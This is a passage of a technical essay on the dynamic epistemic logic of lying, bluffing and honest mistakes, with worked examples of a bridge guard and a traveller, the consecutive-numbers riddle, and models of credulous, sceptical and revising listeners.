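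Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge describe a more extreme case. Alice and Carol both know that Bob is not a spy, but neither knows that the other knows. Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol comes to believe that Alice believes this, but keeps her own belief about Bob and concludes that Alice is mistaken. The update gives this result if Carol already considered it possible that Alice was mistaken about Bob. It removes Carol's arrows to the worlds where Alice knows the truth and keeps her arrows to the worlds where Alice is mistaken.

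If Carol had thought that Alice could not be mistaken about Bob, she would have lost all her arrows. Putting a contradiction, ⊥, for ψ in the listener's axiom gives the general condition:

[¡_aφ]B_b⊥ ↔ (B_a¬φ → B_b¬B_aφ)

A subjective lie thus makes b's beliefs inconsistent exactly when he already believed that the speaker did not believe φ, whereas an objective lie does so exactly when he already believed φ to be false. In the first model of the guard and the traveller, b believed that the speaker thought the bridge was closed, so her lie would have removed all his arrows, even though he had no opinion about the bridge.

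The guard also cannot take back a successful lie, because the traveller would lose his remaining arrows if she admitted that the bridge was closed. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* applies van Ditmarsch's update to Cath, who makes claims about her card, and to her listener Anne. Only Anne's arrows change. The paper prevents the loss of all her arrows by adding a world where the claim about the card is both true and false. Anne keeps her arrows to this world when Cath makes the claim and when Cath then denies it.

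### Three events

Agent announcements also have an action model, with three events:

- !_a, with precondition B_aφ
- ¡_a, with precondition B_a¬φ
- ¡!_a, with precondition ¬(B_aφ ∨ B_a¬φ)

The speaker's only arrow from each event leads back to that event, so she always knows whether she is being truthful, lying or bluffing. Every listener's only arrow from each event leads to !_a.

When the guard who knows whether the bridge is open announces p, the event ¡_a can happen only at *closed* and !_a only at *open*. The event ¡!_a cannot happen, since she is never unsure. The updated model has the worlds (*closed*, ¡_a) and (*open*, !_a). The guard has an arrow from each to itself, and all the traveller's arrows lead to (*open*, !_a), as they did when we deleted arrows directly.

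The general reduction axiom for action models then yields all six axioms in the table, because a listener considers only the event !_a possible, while the speaker considers only the actual event possible.

The action model for an objective lie needed only two events, because the all-seeing speaker outside the model never bluffs.

Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues needed a similar construction for a case where nobody lies, in which someone in a class writes φ on the blackboard and the others later see it without knowing who wrote it. Announcing "someone here knows φ" would not capture this, because the writer knows who wrote it. Their action model has one event for each possible writer a, with precondition K_aφ. The actual writer can tell her own event from the others, but a classmate cannot distinguish between two events in which other people wrote φ. In both cases, a single public announcement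 is not enough because the speaker knows something about the event that her audience doesn't.

### Completeness

The axioms in the table move each announcement past a belief operator. The axioms for basic facts, negation and conjunction have the same form as before, with the new preconditions. For lying, the axiom for a basic fact q is:

[¡_aφ]q ↔ (B_a¬φ → q)

Completeness then follows by the same rewriting argument as for objective lies. Van Ditmarsch states the result for K, K45 and S5, but not for KD45. The result for K45 is correct, but those for K and S5 need qualification.

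The update preserves transitivity and Euclideanness, so updating a K45 model gives another K45 model. The speaker's arrows do not change, and whether a listener's arrow survives depends only on the world it leads to, so the argument for arrow elimination applies here too. Updating a KD45 model may not give another KD45 model, because a listener who believes that the speaker does not believe φ loses all his arrows, which violates seriality.

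S5 has much the same problem as KD45. The two-world model of the guard and the traveller is an S5 model, but after the lie the traveller has no arrow from *closed* to itself, so the new model is not an S5 model. In S5 everything an agent believes is true, so B_bp → p is a theorem. If theorems remained true after every announcement, [¡_ap](B_bp → p) would be a theorem too, but it is false at *closed*, where the lie gives the traveller a false belief. We can still use S5 to describe the situation before anyone speaks. To find out whether a formula about lies holds in every S5 model, we can use the K45 axioms to remove the announcements and check whether the result is valid in S5.

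The speaker's axioms depend on introspection, which K does not guarantee. Suppose that a's only arrow from s leads to a world t where p is true, and her only arrow from t leads to a world where p is false. At s she believes p, but she doesn't believe that she believes it. She can truthfully announce p at s and keeps her arrow to t, so her beliefs at s remain consistent. At t, however, she cannot truthfully announce p, so [!_ap]⊥ is trivially true there and B_a[!_ap]⊥ is true at s. The axiom therefore implies that her beliefs at s become inconsistent after the announcement.

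A simpler set of axioms, suggested by Emiliano Lorini, avoids this difficulty. Let ‡_aφ be the announcement of φ by a with no precondition, so that [‡_aφ]ψ is true at s exactly when ψ is true at s in M_a^φ. The three operators are then abbreviations. For example, [¡_aφ]ψ stands for B_a¬φ → [‡_aφ]ψ. Two axioms for belief replace the six:

- [‡_aφ]B_aψ ↔ B_a[‡_aφ]ψ
- [‡_aφ]B_bψ ↔ B_b(B_aφ → [‡_aφ]ψ)

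The first holds because the speaker's arrows stay the same, and the second because the listener keeps only his arrows to worlds where B_aφ is true. Neither relies on introspection, so both are valid in K. For K, the action model must be changed to give the speaker arrows from every event to every event and let the preconditions determine which event can happen at each world.

### Where the facts do not matter

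The precondition of a subjective lie is B_a¬φ, and the update keeps the listeners' arrows to worlds where B_aφ is true. Whether φ is true at the actual world can affect either one only if the speaker's arrows lead to that world.

Take two worlds, s and s', where p is true at s and false at s'. Suppose that every agent's arrows from s lead to the same worlds as her arrows from s'. Everyone then has the same beliefs at both worlds, so a can lie that p at both or at neither. If she lies, the update deletes arrows based only on where they lead, so it deletes matching arrows from s and s', and everyone still has the same beliefs at s as at s'. The objective lie that p, by contrast, is possible at s' but not at s.

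In the six-world model, the two worlds where the guard thinks the bridge is closed form such a pair. Her only arrow from each leads to the one where she is right, and the traveller's arrows from each lead to all six worlds. She can tell the same lie in both worlds, with the same effect on his beliefs, although the bridge is open in one of them.

Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge ask whether you are lying in an example with higher stakes. Priscilla's furious husband asks you where she is. You think she is already at the railway station with her bags packed, so to protect her you say she is at home. He goes home and finds her there. By the precondition B_a¬φ, you were lying, and you would have been telling the same lie if she had already left.

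## When the two kinds of lie part and when they coincide

The statement that Priscilla was at home was a subjective lie but not an objective one, because it was true. We can apply both operators at the same world of the six-world model to see what else depends on the choice of definition. The results below are our own calculations from the published definitions unless we name a source.

### The bridge in six worlds

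Let p again be "the bridge is open". Each world has a two-letter name. The first letter gives the state of the bridge (O for open, C for closed) and the second gives the guard's opinion (O, C, or U for unsure).

| World | Case if she says "open" | Her arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| OO | honest truth | OO |
| CO | honest mistake | OO |
| OC | accidentally true lie | CC |
| CC | plain lie | CC |
| OU | true bluff | OU and CU |
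| CU | false bluff | OU and CU |

The actual world is OC, where the bridge is open but the guard thinks it is closed. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a similar model with four worlds, in which the listeners do not know what the speaker believes or whether she has an opinion. Their speaker is never wrong, so no world in their model corresponds to OC or CO.

The effect of the lie depends on what the traveller believes about the guard. Suppose first that he is sure she knows whether the bridge is open. His arrows from every world then lead to OO and CC, the two worlds where she has a correct opinion. He is mistaken about her before she speaks, since he has ruled out the actual world.

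The guard now says that the bridge is open. She believes this is false, so the subjective lie ¡_ap can take place. The traveller keeps only his arrows to worlds where she believes p, which leaves him with OO. Three formulas are now true at OC:

- B_bp: the traveller believes that the bridge is open, and he is right.
- B_bB_ap: he believes that the guard thinks so too, and he is wrong.
- B_a(¬p ∧ B_bp): the guard believes that the bridge is closed and that he thinks it is open.

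The third formula holds because her arrow from OC leads to CC, where the bridge is closed and the traveller's only arrow leads to OO. She thinks she has misled him about the bridge, but she has misled him only about what she believes. Augustine described this outcome around 395, in a passage that van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote. He wrote that a liar who happens to say something true and is believed does not deceive, except "in so far as he is thought to know or think as he utters".

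Now suppose the traveller considers all six worlds possible. As we saw in the previous section, he keeps his arrows to OO and CO, so he learns what the guard seems to believe but remains unsure about the bridge. This time the guard correctly believes that she has not convinced him, because he is also unsure at CC, the only world she considers possible.

A more suspicious traveller might think that the guard is always wrong, and so consider only OC and CO possible. After the lie he keeps only CO and concludes that the bridge is closed. The guard's statement was true, but because the traveller took it to be sincere, he now has a false belief about whether the bridge is open.

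These travellers share a false belief about the guard's opinion. This is true in general for subjective lies about basic facts, because the lie ¡_ap always makes a listener believe that the speaker believes p. If the speaker's beliefs are consistent, the listener is wrong about them. An objective lie that p, by contrast, always gives the listener a false belief about p.

### The same words from outside the model

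The objective lie ¡p cannot take place at OC, because p is true there. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove the general fact:

[¡φ]⊥ ↔ φ

At OC, [¡p]ψ is therefore trivially true for every ψ, so we can't use the operator to work out how the guard's words affect the traveller.

The outside operator that can take place at OC is the truthful announcement !p, which deletes every arrow leading to a world where the bridge is closed. The traveller who trusts the guard's judgment keeps his arrow to OO, as he did after her lie. The traveller who considers all six worlds possible keeps his arrows to OO, OC and OU, so he now believes that the bridge is open. He did not believe this after the guard's lie, and he has no more reason to trust her judgment than before.

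The effect on the guard is worse. The update treats her as one more listener, so what happens to her depends on her opinion:

- If she thinks the bridge is open, her only arrow leads to OO and survives.
- If she is unsure, she loses her arrow to CU and comes to believe that the bridge is open, as though she had talked herself into it.
- If she thinks it is closed, as at OC, she loses her only arrow and believes everything.

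Where p is false, the operator is ¡p instead of !p, but the arrows change in the same way. The outside operators therefore leave the guard's beliefs about the bridge unchanged only when she is sincere. This includes CO, where she is honestly mistaken but the definition calls her statement a lie.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also sketch an action model that falls between the two approaches. In the guard's case, the actual event has the precondition B_a¬p, but the traveller takes it for an event with the precondition p. The guard must believe that her statement is false, as in a subjective lie, while the traveller accepts the statement itself, as in an objective one. The model works well in their example, where everyone knows that the speaker knows whether p is true.

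It works less well in the six-world model. At OC the event can take place and the guard keeps her belief, but the traveller who considers all six worlds possible comes to believe p, however little he trusts her judgment. He also considers it possible that her beliefs have become inconsistent. One of the worlds he still considers possible is OC paired with the event whose precondition is p. From there the guard's arrow would have to lead to CC paired with the same event, but that world doesn't exist because p is false at CC.

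### Conditions for agreement

Whether an announcement of φ is a lie of either kind depends only on the preconditions, ¬φ and B_a¬φ. Two implications connect them:

- B_a¬φ → ¬φ: if a believes φ is false, it is false. Every subjective lie that φ is then also an objective lie.
- ¬φ → B_a¬φ: if φ is false, a believes that it is. Every objective lie that φ is then also a subjective lie, as long as a is the one who says it.

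Of the six cases, B_a¬φ → ¬φ rules out accidentally true lies, while ¬φ → B_a¬φ rules out honest mistakes and false bluffs.

Either implication can hold without the other. An S5 speaker always satisfies B_a¬φ → ¬φ because what she knows is true, but she can still say something false that she is unsure about. A guard who always believes the bridge is closed satisfies ¬p → B_a¬p, where p means that the bridge is open. If she says "open" when the bridge is closed, she lies subjectively, but she also lies subjectively if she says it when the bridge is open, and then her statement is true.

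Each implication concerns a single statement, so a speaker with false beliefs can still satisfy both for much of what she says. Sartre's story *The Wall* gives an example, which *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* retells in simplified form. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. Pablo first tells his interrogators that Ramon is in Madrid. When they press him again, he says that Ramon is at the cemetery, where they find Ramon and kill him.

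Both statements are subjective lies, but only the one about Madrid is an objective lie. Pablo correctly believes that Ramon is not in Madrid, though he infers this from a mistaken belief about where Ramon is. The paper calls the statement about Madrid an "objective lie" and the one about the cemetery an "erroneous lie". An objective lie in the paper's sense must be dishonest as well as false, so it corresponds to the plain lie in the table above.

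A speaker who is right about the matter in question satisfies both implications for that statement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention a court that asks a witness whether the accused was at home with her on a certain evening. The court assumes that she knows the answer, even if nobody can check it. If the court is right, she says something false exactly when she says something she believes to be false, so it makes no difference which definition we use.

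The speaker is in a poor position to notice when her statement is only one kind of lie. At OC the guard considers only CC possible. Her statement is a plain lie at CC, so she believes she is telling both a subjective and an objective lie. At CO she considers only OO possible and believes she is telling neither. OU and CU, where she has no opinion, are the only cases in which she considers it possible that her statement is one kind of lie but not the other.

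### The all-seeing speaker

We can also ask which speakers satisfy both implications for every φ, whatever the facts are. The implication B_a¬φ → ¬φ always holds exactly when the speaker's accessibility relation is reflexive, because a speaker who never rules out the actual world never believes anything false.

The other implication, ¬φ → B_a¬φ, is much harder to satisfy. Suppose an a-arrow leads from s to a different world t, and let φ be a basic fact that is true only at t. Then φ is false at s, but a considers it possible there, so the implication fails. For the implication to hold whatever the facts, a speaker must have no arrows between different worlds. If her beliefs are also consistent, at least one arrow leaves each world, so it must lead back to that same world.

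A consistent speaker who always recognises falsehoods never believes one. Substituting ¬φ for φ in ¬φ → B_a¬φ gives φ → B_aφ, so a believes every truth. If φ were true and a also believed ¬φ, her beliefs would be inconsistent.

The two kinds of lie therefore always coincide for only one consistent speaker, the agent g from the section on objective lies, whom van Ditmarsch calls "god or the devil". His proposition that the lies ¡_gφ and ¡φ have the same consequences holds because g believes φ exactly where φ is true, so deleting the listeners' arrows to worlds where g does not believe φ is the same as deleting their arrows to worlds where φ is false.

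This argument covers the listeners' arrows but not g's own. If φ is false at the actual world, ¡φ deletes g's arrow there, so g ends up believing everything, whereas ¡_gφ leaves the arrow in place. B_g⊥ is therefore true after ¡φ and false after ¡_gφ. The proposition must be further restricted to consequences that do not mention g's beliefs. This hardly affects its purpose, since g stands for a speaker outside the model, whose beliefs the model would normally leave out.

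### Statements about one's own beliefs

Every KD45 agent is as reliable as g on one subject, her own beliefs. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, a paper on the logic of everything an agent knows, calls a formula *i*-subjective if it is a Boolean combination of statements about agent i's attitudes. "Subjective" here describes what the formula is about, not a kind of lie. The guard's statements "I believe the bridge is open" and "I don't know whether the bridge is open" both qualify.

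For such statements the two kinds of lie coincide. If φ is a Boolean combination of formulas that begin with B_a, then in KD45:

B_a¬φ ↔ ¬φ

To prove this, suppose that an a-arrow leads from s to t. By transitivity, a's arrows from s reach every world that they reach from t, and by Euclideanness the converse holds. Agent a therefore has the same beliefs at s and t. Since φ depends only on what she believes, it has the same truth value at both.

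If φ is false at s, it is thus false at every world that a considers possible there, so B_a¬φ is true at s. Conversely, suppose that B_a¬φ is true at s. By seriality, a considers at least one world possible there. Since φ is false at that world, it is false at s too.

The proof uses all three conditions of KD45. An agent with no arrows believes that all her statements are false, including true ones about her beliefs. An agent without introspection can also be wrong about her own beliefs. One such speaker, from the section on subjective lies, believes p but also believes that she does not believe it. If she says "I believe p", she tells an accidentally true lie about her own mind. People may well be in this position sometimes, but KD45 excludes it.

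The two kinds of lie can differ even when a statement mentions the speaker's beliefs. When the guard says "The traveller believes that I think the bridge is open", her statement is about the traveller. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* treats such a statement as being as objective, from her point of view, as one about a basic fact. She can be wrong about what the traveller believes, so she can lie about it and accidentally tell the truth.

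Even with this result, the two operators are not interchangeable. An outside lie that B_ap and the guard's own lie that B_ap now have equivalent preconditions and change the traveller's arrows in the same way, but the outside lie still makes the guard's beliefs inconsistent.

Wiegmann and Viebahn (2021), in *True lies and Moorean redundancy*, turn an accidentally true lie that p into a false statement by adding the words "and I believe that p". At OC the bridge is open but the guard does not believe it, so "The bridge is open and I believe that it is open" is false. They restrict their argument to speakers who are right about what they believe, a condition that introspection ensures in KD45. The next table classifies three things the guard might say.

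| World | "It is open" (p) | "I believe it is open" (B_ap) | "It is open and I believe it is" (p ∧ B_ap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | honest truth | honest truth | honest truth |
| CO | honest mistake | honest truth | honest mistake |
| OC | accidentally true lie | plain lie | plain lie |
| CC | plain lie | plain lie | plain lie |
| OU | true bluff | plain lie | plain lie |
| CU | false bluff | plain lie | plain lie |

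The column for B_ap contains only honest truths and plain lies, as would a column for g. For p ∧ B_ap, every subjective lie is false, but the guard can still make an honest mistake about the bridge.

### Bluffing about the bridge, lying about oneself

Van Ditmarsch points out a puzzle in the rows for OU and CU. A guard who is unsure whether the bridge is open is bluffing if she says "it is open" but lying if she says "I believe it is open". She does not believe p, so by negative introspection she believes that she does not believe it. This belief, B_a¬B_ap, is the precondition for lying that B_ap.

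The difference is hard to defend, since both statements have the same effect. After "it is open", the traveller keeps only his arrows to worlds where B_ap is true. After "I believe it is open", he keeps only those to worlds where B_aB_ap is true. In KD45 these are the same worlds. The two sentences also often serve the same purpose in everyday conversation.

Van Ditmarsch would prefer to call both statements bluffs because, in his view, a speaker who announces B_ap is really announcing p. Removing one "I believe" from the front of a sentence doesn't handle every case, since "I believe that I believe p" should also count as announcing p, and "I believe p and I believe q" as announcing p ∧ q. He therefore defines the strict content of an announcement, using a normal form in which no belief operator for an agent occurs directly inside another for the same agent.

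*Knowledge Compilation in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logics* (2018) calls this the alternating agent operator property and gives a procedure for converting any K45 formula into a normal form that has it. The procedure can make a formula doubly exponentially longer, or singly exponentially longer if the formula already has the property. Finding the strict content of a complicated statement could therefore take a lot of computation.

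Apart from tautologies, a strict content has this form:

(ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψₙ) ∧ ¬B_a¬ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬B_a¬ψₙ

Each ψ describes the basic facts and what agents other than a believe, though these beliefs may be about a. The whole formula is true exactly when at least one ψ is true and a considers each of them possible. An announcement is strictly lying if a believes its strict content is false, and strictly bluffing if she has no opinion about it.

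For "I believe the bridge is open", the only ψ is p, so the strict content is p ∧ ¬B_a¬p. An unsure guard considers both OU and CU possible. The strict content is true at OU and false at CU, so she is strictly bluffing, as van Ditmarsch wanted. A guard who thinks the bridge is closed is strictly lying.

However, the strict content adds to p the clause "and I do not believe that it is closed", which Wiegmann and Viebahn also use to turn accidentally true lies into false statements. At each of the six worlds, the guard's attitude (truthful, lying or bluffing) is the same whether we use p or p ∧ ¬B_a¬p. The two formulas differ in truth value only at OC, where p is true and p ∧ ¬B_a¬p is false. If we judged her statement by its strict content, her accidentally true lie would become a plain one. To keep the two kinds of lie apart, we should use the strict content only to decide her attitude, and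 her original statement to decide whether what she said is true.

The definition asks for a strict formula "equivalent" to the one announced, but B_ap and p ∧ ¬B_a¬p are not equivalent, since only B_ap is true at CO. In the proof, van Ditmarsch aims instead to provide a strict formula that a believes exactly when she believes the original.

Some statements have no strict counterpart even in this weaker sense, contrary to his proposition that all of them do. One is "I know whether the bridge is open", or B_ap ∨ B_a¬p. Suppose a speaker would believe some strict content if she considered possible only worlds where the bridge is open, and also if she considered possible only worlds where it is closed. She would then believe it if she considered all of these worlds possible, because each world would still make some ψ true and each ψ would still be true in some world. But then she would not know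 whether the bridge is open. The proof fails for this case because it depends on the normal form of B_aφ never needing a disjunction of different states of belief.

The gap matters little, because these statements do not raise the original puzzle. A guard who has no idea whether the bridge is open but says she knows is lying about herself, and the ordinary precondition B_a¬φ already counts this as a lie. She is not bluffing about the bridge, since she has not said whether it is open. "I don't know whether the bridge is open" does have a strict counterpart, (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ ¬B_a¬p ∧ ¬B_ap, which is equivalent to the statement itself. If the guard at OC says this to avoid answering the traveller, she is lying by every definition, even though she is wrong about the bridge.

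## What the listener can work out: lie, bluff or mistake

When a guard says that a closed bridge is open, she may be lying, bluffing or mistaken. She can always tell her own lies from her mistakes because her beliefs differ in the two cases, though when she is mistaken she thinks she is telling the truth.

The traveller is worse off because in KD45 he can be wrong about both the bridge and what the guard thinks of it. Van Ditmarsch therefore describes only what the listener believes about the speaker. When she says φ, he takes her to be mistaken if he believes ¬φ ∧ B_aφ and lying if he believes B_a¬φ, but he could be wrong in either case.

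*Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation* (Chow, 2020) gives an example in which Bill tells Alice that whales are mammals, and Alice doesn't accept it. She concludes that Bill is either malicious or misinformed, but she can't decide which without further information.

### What common knowledge adds

The further information can come from the rules of the situation. Many games begin with common knowledge of what each player might know. Card players all know that each of them sees only her own cards, all know that they all know this, and so on. In such cases van Ditmarsch gives the listener knowledge as well as belief. A speaker who says φ is mistaken if K_b(¬φ ∧ B_aφ) holds, and lying if K_bK_a¬φ holds. Since knowledge is never false, a listener who meets either condition has classified the statement correctly.

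In a starting position of this kind, everyone's beliefs are correct, and S5 rules out honest mistakes, as the opening section showed. The first false announcement must therefore be a lie or a bluff. Mistakes become possible only after a dishonest announcement has given someone a false belief.

### Catching a lie

Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a riddle from 1953. Anne and Bill each receive a natural number in private, and it is common knowledge that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill says he doesn't know hers. Anne then says she knows his number, and Bill says he knows hers. The riddle is to explain how all four statements can be true.

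Let (2,3) be the world where Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. The worlds that matter form a chain, in which each link joins two worlds that Anne (a) or Bill (b) cannot tell apart:

(0,1) —b— (2,1) —a— (2,3) —b— (4,3) —a— (4,5) …

Anne's first statement rules out (0,1), because if she had 0 she would know that Bill has 1. Bill's reply then rules out (2,1), because if he had 1 he would now know that Anne has 2. Anne was unsure between (2,1) and (2,3), so she learns that Bill has 3. When she says that she knows, Bill can rule out (4,3), where she would still be unsure, and he learns that she has 2.

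Now suppose that Anne begins by saying "I know your number" instead. In this chain the statement is true only at (0,1). Its effect depends on the numbers they actually have:

| Actual numbers | Anne's statement | What Bill concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | honest truth | Anne has 0, which is right |
| (2,1) | plain lie | Anne has 0, which is wrong |
| (2,3) | plain lie | Anne is lying |
| (4,3) | plain lie | Anne is lying |

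At (2,3), Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4, and with either number she would be unsure of his. He therefore knows that she doesn't know his number, and that she knows she doesn't. This is the condition K_bK_a¬φ, so she is lying and not mistaken. She can't be bluffing either, since introspective players always know whether they are unsure. Anne couldn't tell whether Bill would catch her, because she thought he might have 1, in which case he would believe her. If she had held 4, she would have known that he would catch her.

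All the listeners in the last three sections were credulous: they accepted every announcement, even when it made their beliefs inconsistent. A credulous Bill cannot make proper use of his discovery. At (2,3), Anne's lie removes all his arrows, so he ends up believing both that she lied and that she didn't. Aucher's *Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* (2008) calls a formula "crazy" if announcing it publicly makes at least one agent's beliefs inconsistent.

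Van Ditmarsch ends the game here, with Bill objecting "That's a lie," but also considers treating the objection as a further announcement, in which Bill in effect says that he believes a contradiction. Anne can then work out that Bill has 3, because he would have believed her if he had 1.

But Bill could also be lying when he objects. At (2,1) he believes that Anne has 0 and was honest. If he says "That's a lie" anyway, he says something he believes to be false, although Anne did lie. His objection is an accidentally true lie if it is about Anne, but van Ditmarsch formalises it as a statement about Bill's own beliefs, which makes it a plain lie.

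### Sceptical listeners

A sceptical listener rejects whatever contradicts his beliefs. Steiner (2006) proposed the basic rule in *A system for consistency preserving belief change*. If the listener already believes the opposite of the announcement, he keeps all his arrows; otherwise he loses arrows as before. Kooi and Renne (2011) proposed a similar rule in *Arrow Update Logic*, which they called a cautious update.

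Steiner compares the sceptic to someone who receives unwelcome news by telephone, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up before the caller can repeat the message. Van Ditmarsch replies that the comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the caller can't tell this person from one who would have accepted the message. A speaker inside the model often doesn't know how the listener will react, though an outside observer would.

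Chow considers both ignoring information that one recognises as false and accepting its negation, and proves that the resulting logics are equivalent as long as every statement is either true or false. For a basic fact φ, this is because a listener who knows that φ is false already accepts ¬φ.

With several listeners, scepticism becomes more complicated because one may accept what another rejects. When the speaker is outside the model, van Ditmarsch needs three events for a single listener (a believable truth, a believable lie and an unbelievable announcement) and seven for two. A listener who rejects the announcement may still change his view of what another listener believes. Suppose you are sure that the bridge is closed, but you think your companion may be undecided. After you both hear that it is open, you will consider it possible that she now believes it is open.

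For a speaker inside the model, van Ditmarsch takes the three events of agent announcement logic and splits each according to whether the listener already believes ¬φ. This gives six events:

| Speaker's attitude | Listener considers φ possible (¬B_b¬φ) | Listener already believes ¬φ (B_b¬φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: B_aφ | !_a | !!_a |
| Lying: B_a¬φ | ¡_a | ¡¡_a |
| Bluffing: ¬(B_aφ ∨ B_a¬φ) | ¡!_a | ¡¡!!_a |

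The listener's only arrow from each event in the middle column leads to !_a, so he takes the speaker to be truthful, as a credulous listener would. He has arrows from each event in the last column to all three events in that column, so his arrows between worlds all survive. The speaker has arrows from each event to both events in the same row, so she knows her own attitude but does not learn from the event whether the listener finds her believable.

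If Anne lies at (2,3), a sceptical Bill remains unsure whether she has 2 or 4, but he correctly and consistently believes that she is lying, because she would be lying in either case. Van Ditmarsch adds that Bill has an informal reason to favour 2, since if Anne had 4, she would have known that her lie would fail. The update leaves out this inference because it depends on her motive for lying.

Bill can identify the lie because he knows that Anne cannot be mistaken, but the traveller at the bridge cannot rule out that the guard is mistaken. Suppose he has seen the barrier and believes that the bridge is closed, but has no idea what the guard thinks. In the six-world model he considers CO, CC and CU possible, where the guard is wrong, right and unsure respectively. The guard then lies that the bridge is open. Van Ditmarsch describes the sceptic as charitable. He dismisses the idea that she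 is lying, so he wrongly concludes that she believes what she says and is mistaken (¬p ∧ B_ap).

The six events do not give this result. The traveller keeps all his arrows, so he still thinks that the guard may be mistaken, lying or bluffing. The model has a second problem when the traveller has no opinion about the bridge but is sure that the guard thinks it is closed. He considers p possible, so the middle column applies and he loses all his arrows, as a credulous listener would, although scepticism was supposed to prevent this.

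Both problems disappear if we replace the test B_b¬φ with B_b¬B_aφ, which checks whether the listener believes that the speaker does not believe φ. If he doesn't believe this, he can take her to be sincere without contradicting himself, and the traveller who saw the barrier concludes that she is mistaken. If he does, he keeps his beliefs and concludes that she is being dishonest. Van Ditmarsch himself later replaced the six-event model.

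### Revising listeners

A sceptic who starts with a firm false belief will never give it up, however many honest people correct him. A revising listener accepts new information and gives up the old beliefs that conflict with it. Van Ditmarsch mentions the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose hero states a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and people believe him every time. A credulous listener in the logical sense would have held inconsistent beliefs after the second statement.

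To revise his beliefs, a listener needs fallback options, which plausibility models provide. For each agent a, such a model has an equivalence relation ∼_a, which links the worlds that a cannot tell apart, and a ranking of the linked worlds from most to least plausible. Knowledge and belief then have separate definitions:

- K_aφ is true at s if φ is true at every world linked to s by ∼_a.
- B_aφ is true at s if φ is true at the most plausible of those worlds.

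There is always at least one most plausible world, so beliefs defined this way are consistent. They also satisfy the other conditions of KD45.

In *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, Smets matches the ways new information can change such a model to how much the agent trusts the source. If the source of an announcement φ is infallible, the agent deletes every world where φ is false. If she trusts the source strongly but not absolutely, she performs a radical upgrade, which ranks every world where φ is true above every world where it is false. If she barely trusts the source, she performs a conservative upgrade, which moves only the most plausible worlds where φ is true to the top.

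In Smets's example, Professor Winestein feels like a genius and knows that he is either a genius or drunk. He thinks it most plausible that he is a sober genius, next that he is drunk and not a genius, and least plausible that he is a drunken genius, which is the truth. His friend Mary tells him that he is drunk. Whether he makes a radical or a conservative upgrade, he then believes that he is drunk and not a genius. If she then tells him that he is a genius after all, he will believe that he is a drunken genius if his first upgrade was radical, but go back to believing that he is a sober genius if it was conservative.

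Upgrades work the same way when the information is false, so we can use them to model lies. Van Ditmarsch represents a lie by an outside speaker with two events, a truth and a lie, and the listener considers the truth more plausible. This amounts to a radical upgrade, which, unlike arrow elimination, allows the listener to be corrected later. A traveller who has believed the lie that the bridge is open still considers the *closed* world possible, though less plausible, and an honest person can make it the most plausible again.

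Smets credits Aucher with the idea of ranking events as well as worlds. Aucher used numerical degrees of belief, which Baltag and Smets replaced with a qualitative rule in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008). Their Action-Priority rule compares world-event pairs that the agent cannot tell apart. The pair with the more plausible event ranks higher. If the events are equally plausible, the pair with the more plausible world ranks higher. The agent's beliefs about the present event therefore take priority over her earlier beliefs.

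Van Ditmarsch applies this rule to agent announcements. The speaker knows whether she is being truthful, bluffing or lying, while the listener can't exclude any of the three. He considers truthfulness most plausible, then bluffing, then lying. Van Ditmarsch puts lying last because it seems worse than bluffing, and thinks this is about as charitable as a listener can be.

Suppose that the traveller who saw the barrier considers all six worlds possible but finds every closed world more plausible than every open one. Apart from that he has no preferences. When the guard says that the bridge is open, the rule gives him this ranking, from most to least plausible:

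1. CO (honest mistake)
2. OO (honest truth)
3. CU (false bluff)
4. OU (true bluff)
5. CC (plain lie)
6. OC (accidentally true lie)

He now believes that she is honestly mistaken. He accepts that she thinks the bridge is open, but not that it is open, so even a revising listener does not always believe what he hears. If he had been certain that she knew the truth, he would have had only CC and OO to compare. The announcement would then have put OO first, and he would have come to believe that the bridge is open.

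The lower ranks matter when the traveller gets more evidence. If he learns for certain that the guard did not believe what she said, he deletes CO and OO and concludes that she was bluffing. If he also learns that she had a definite opinion, only CC and OC are left, and he concludes that she told a plain lie. If he then finds that the bridge is open after all, only OC is left, and he concludes that her lie was accidentally true.

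This ordering treats an honest mistake as truthful, so other things being equal, the listener will explain a false statement as a mistake before he considers a lie. That may suit a traveller asking for directions better than a judge hearing a witness with a strong motive to lie. The ordering is an assumption, and the same rule works just as well for a listener who ranks lying first.

Even a charitable listener recognises a lie when no other explanation is left. In the riddle, a Bill who revises his beliefs knows at (2,3) that Anne is lying, because she lies in both worlds he can't exclude. Smets gives a similar example with three children, two of whom have mud on their heads. Each child can see the others' heads but not their own. After their father says that at least one of them is dirty, the two dirty children secretly tell each other the truth, and both then announce that they know they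 are dirty. The third child can see that neither could have worked this out so soon. With ordinary action models he would come to believe everything, but with plausibility added he realises that the others cheated.

None of these listeners becomes warier with experience. Bill may catch Anne lying and still rank honesty first the next time she speaks. Van Ditmarsch suggests keeping a record of past lies so that players can adapt to them, and Chow sketches a logic in which an agent's trust in others changes over time.

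### A mistake caused by a lie

In another version of the riddle, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and then Bill lies. He has 3 and is still unsure whether Anne has 2 or 4, but he says "I know your number." This would be true if he had 1, because Anne's statement would have ruled out her having 0. Anne considers it possible that he has 1, so she believes him and concludes that he has 1. She then says that she knows his number.

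Anne's statement is an honest mistake. "Know" here must mean that she is right as well as sure. If she had said only that she was sure of Bill's number, her statement would have been true, because sincere statements about one's own beliefs are always true in KD45.

Bill learns Anne's number from her mistake. If she had 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5 and could not know her number in either case, so she would have caught his lie. Since she believed it, he correctly concludes that she has 2.

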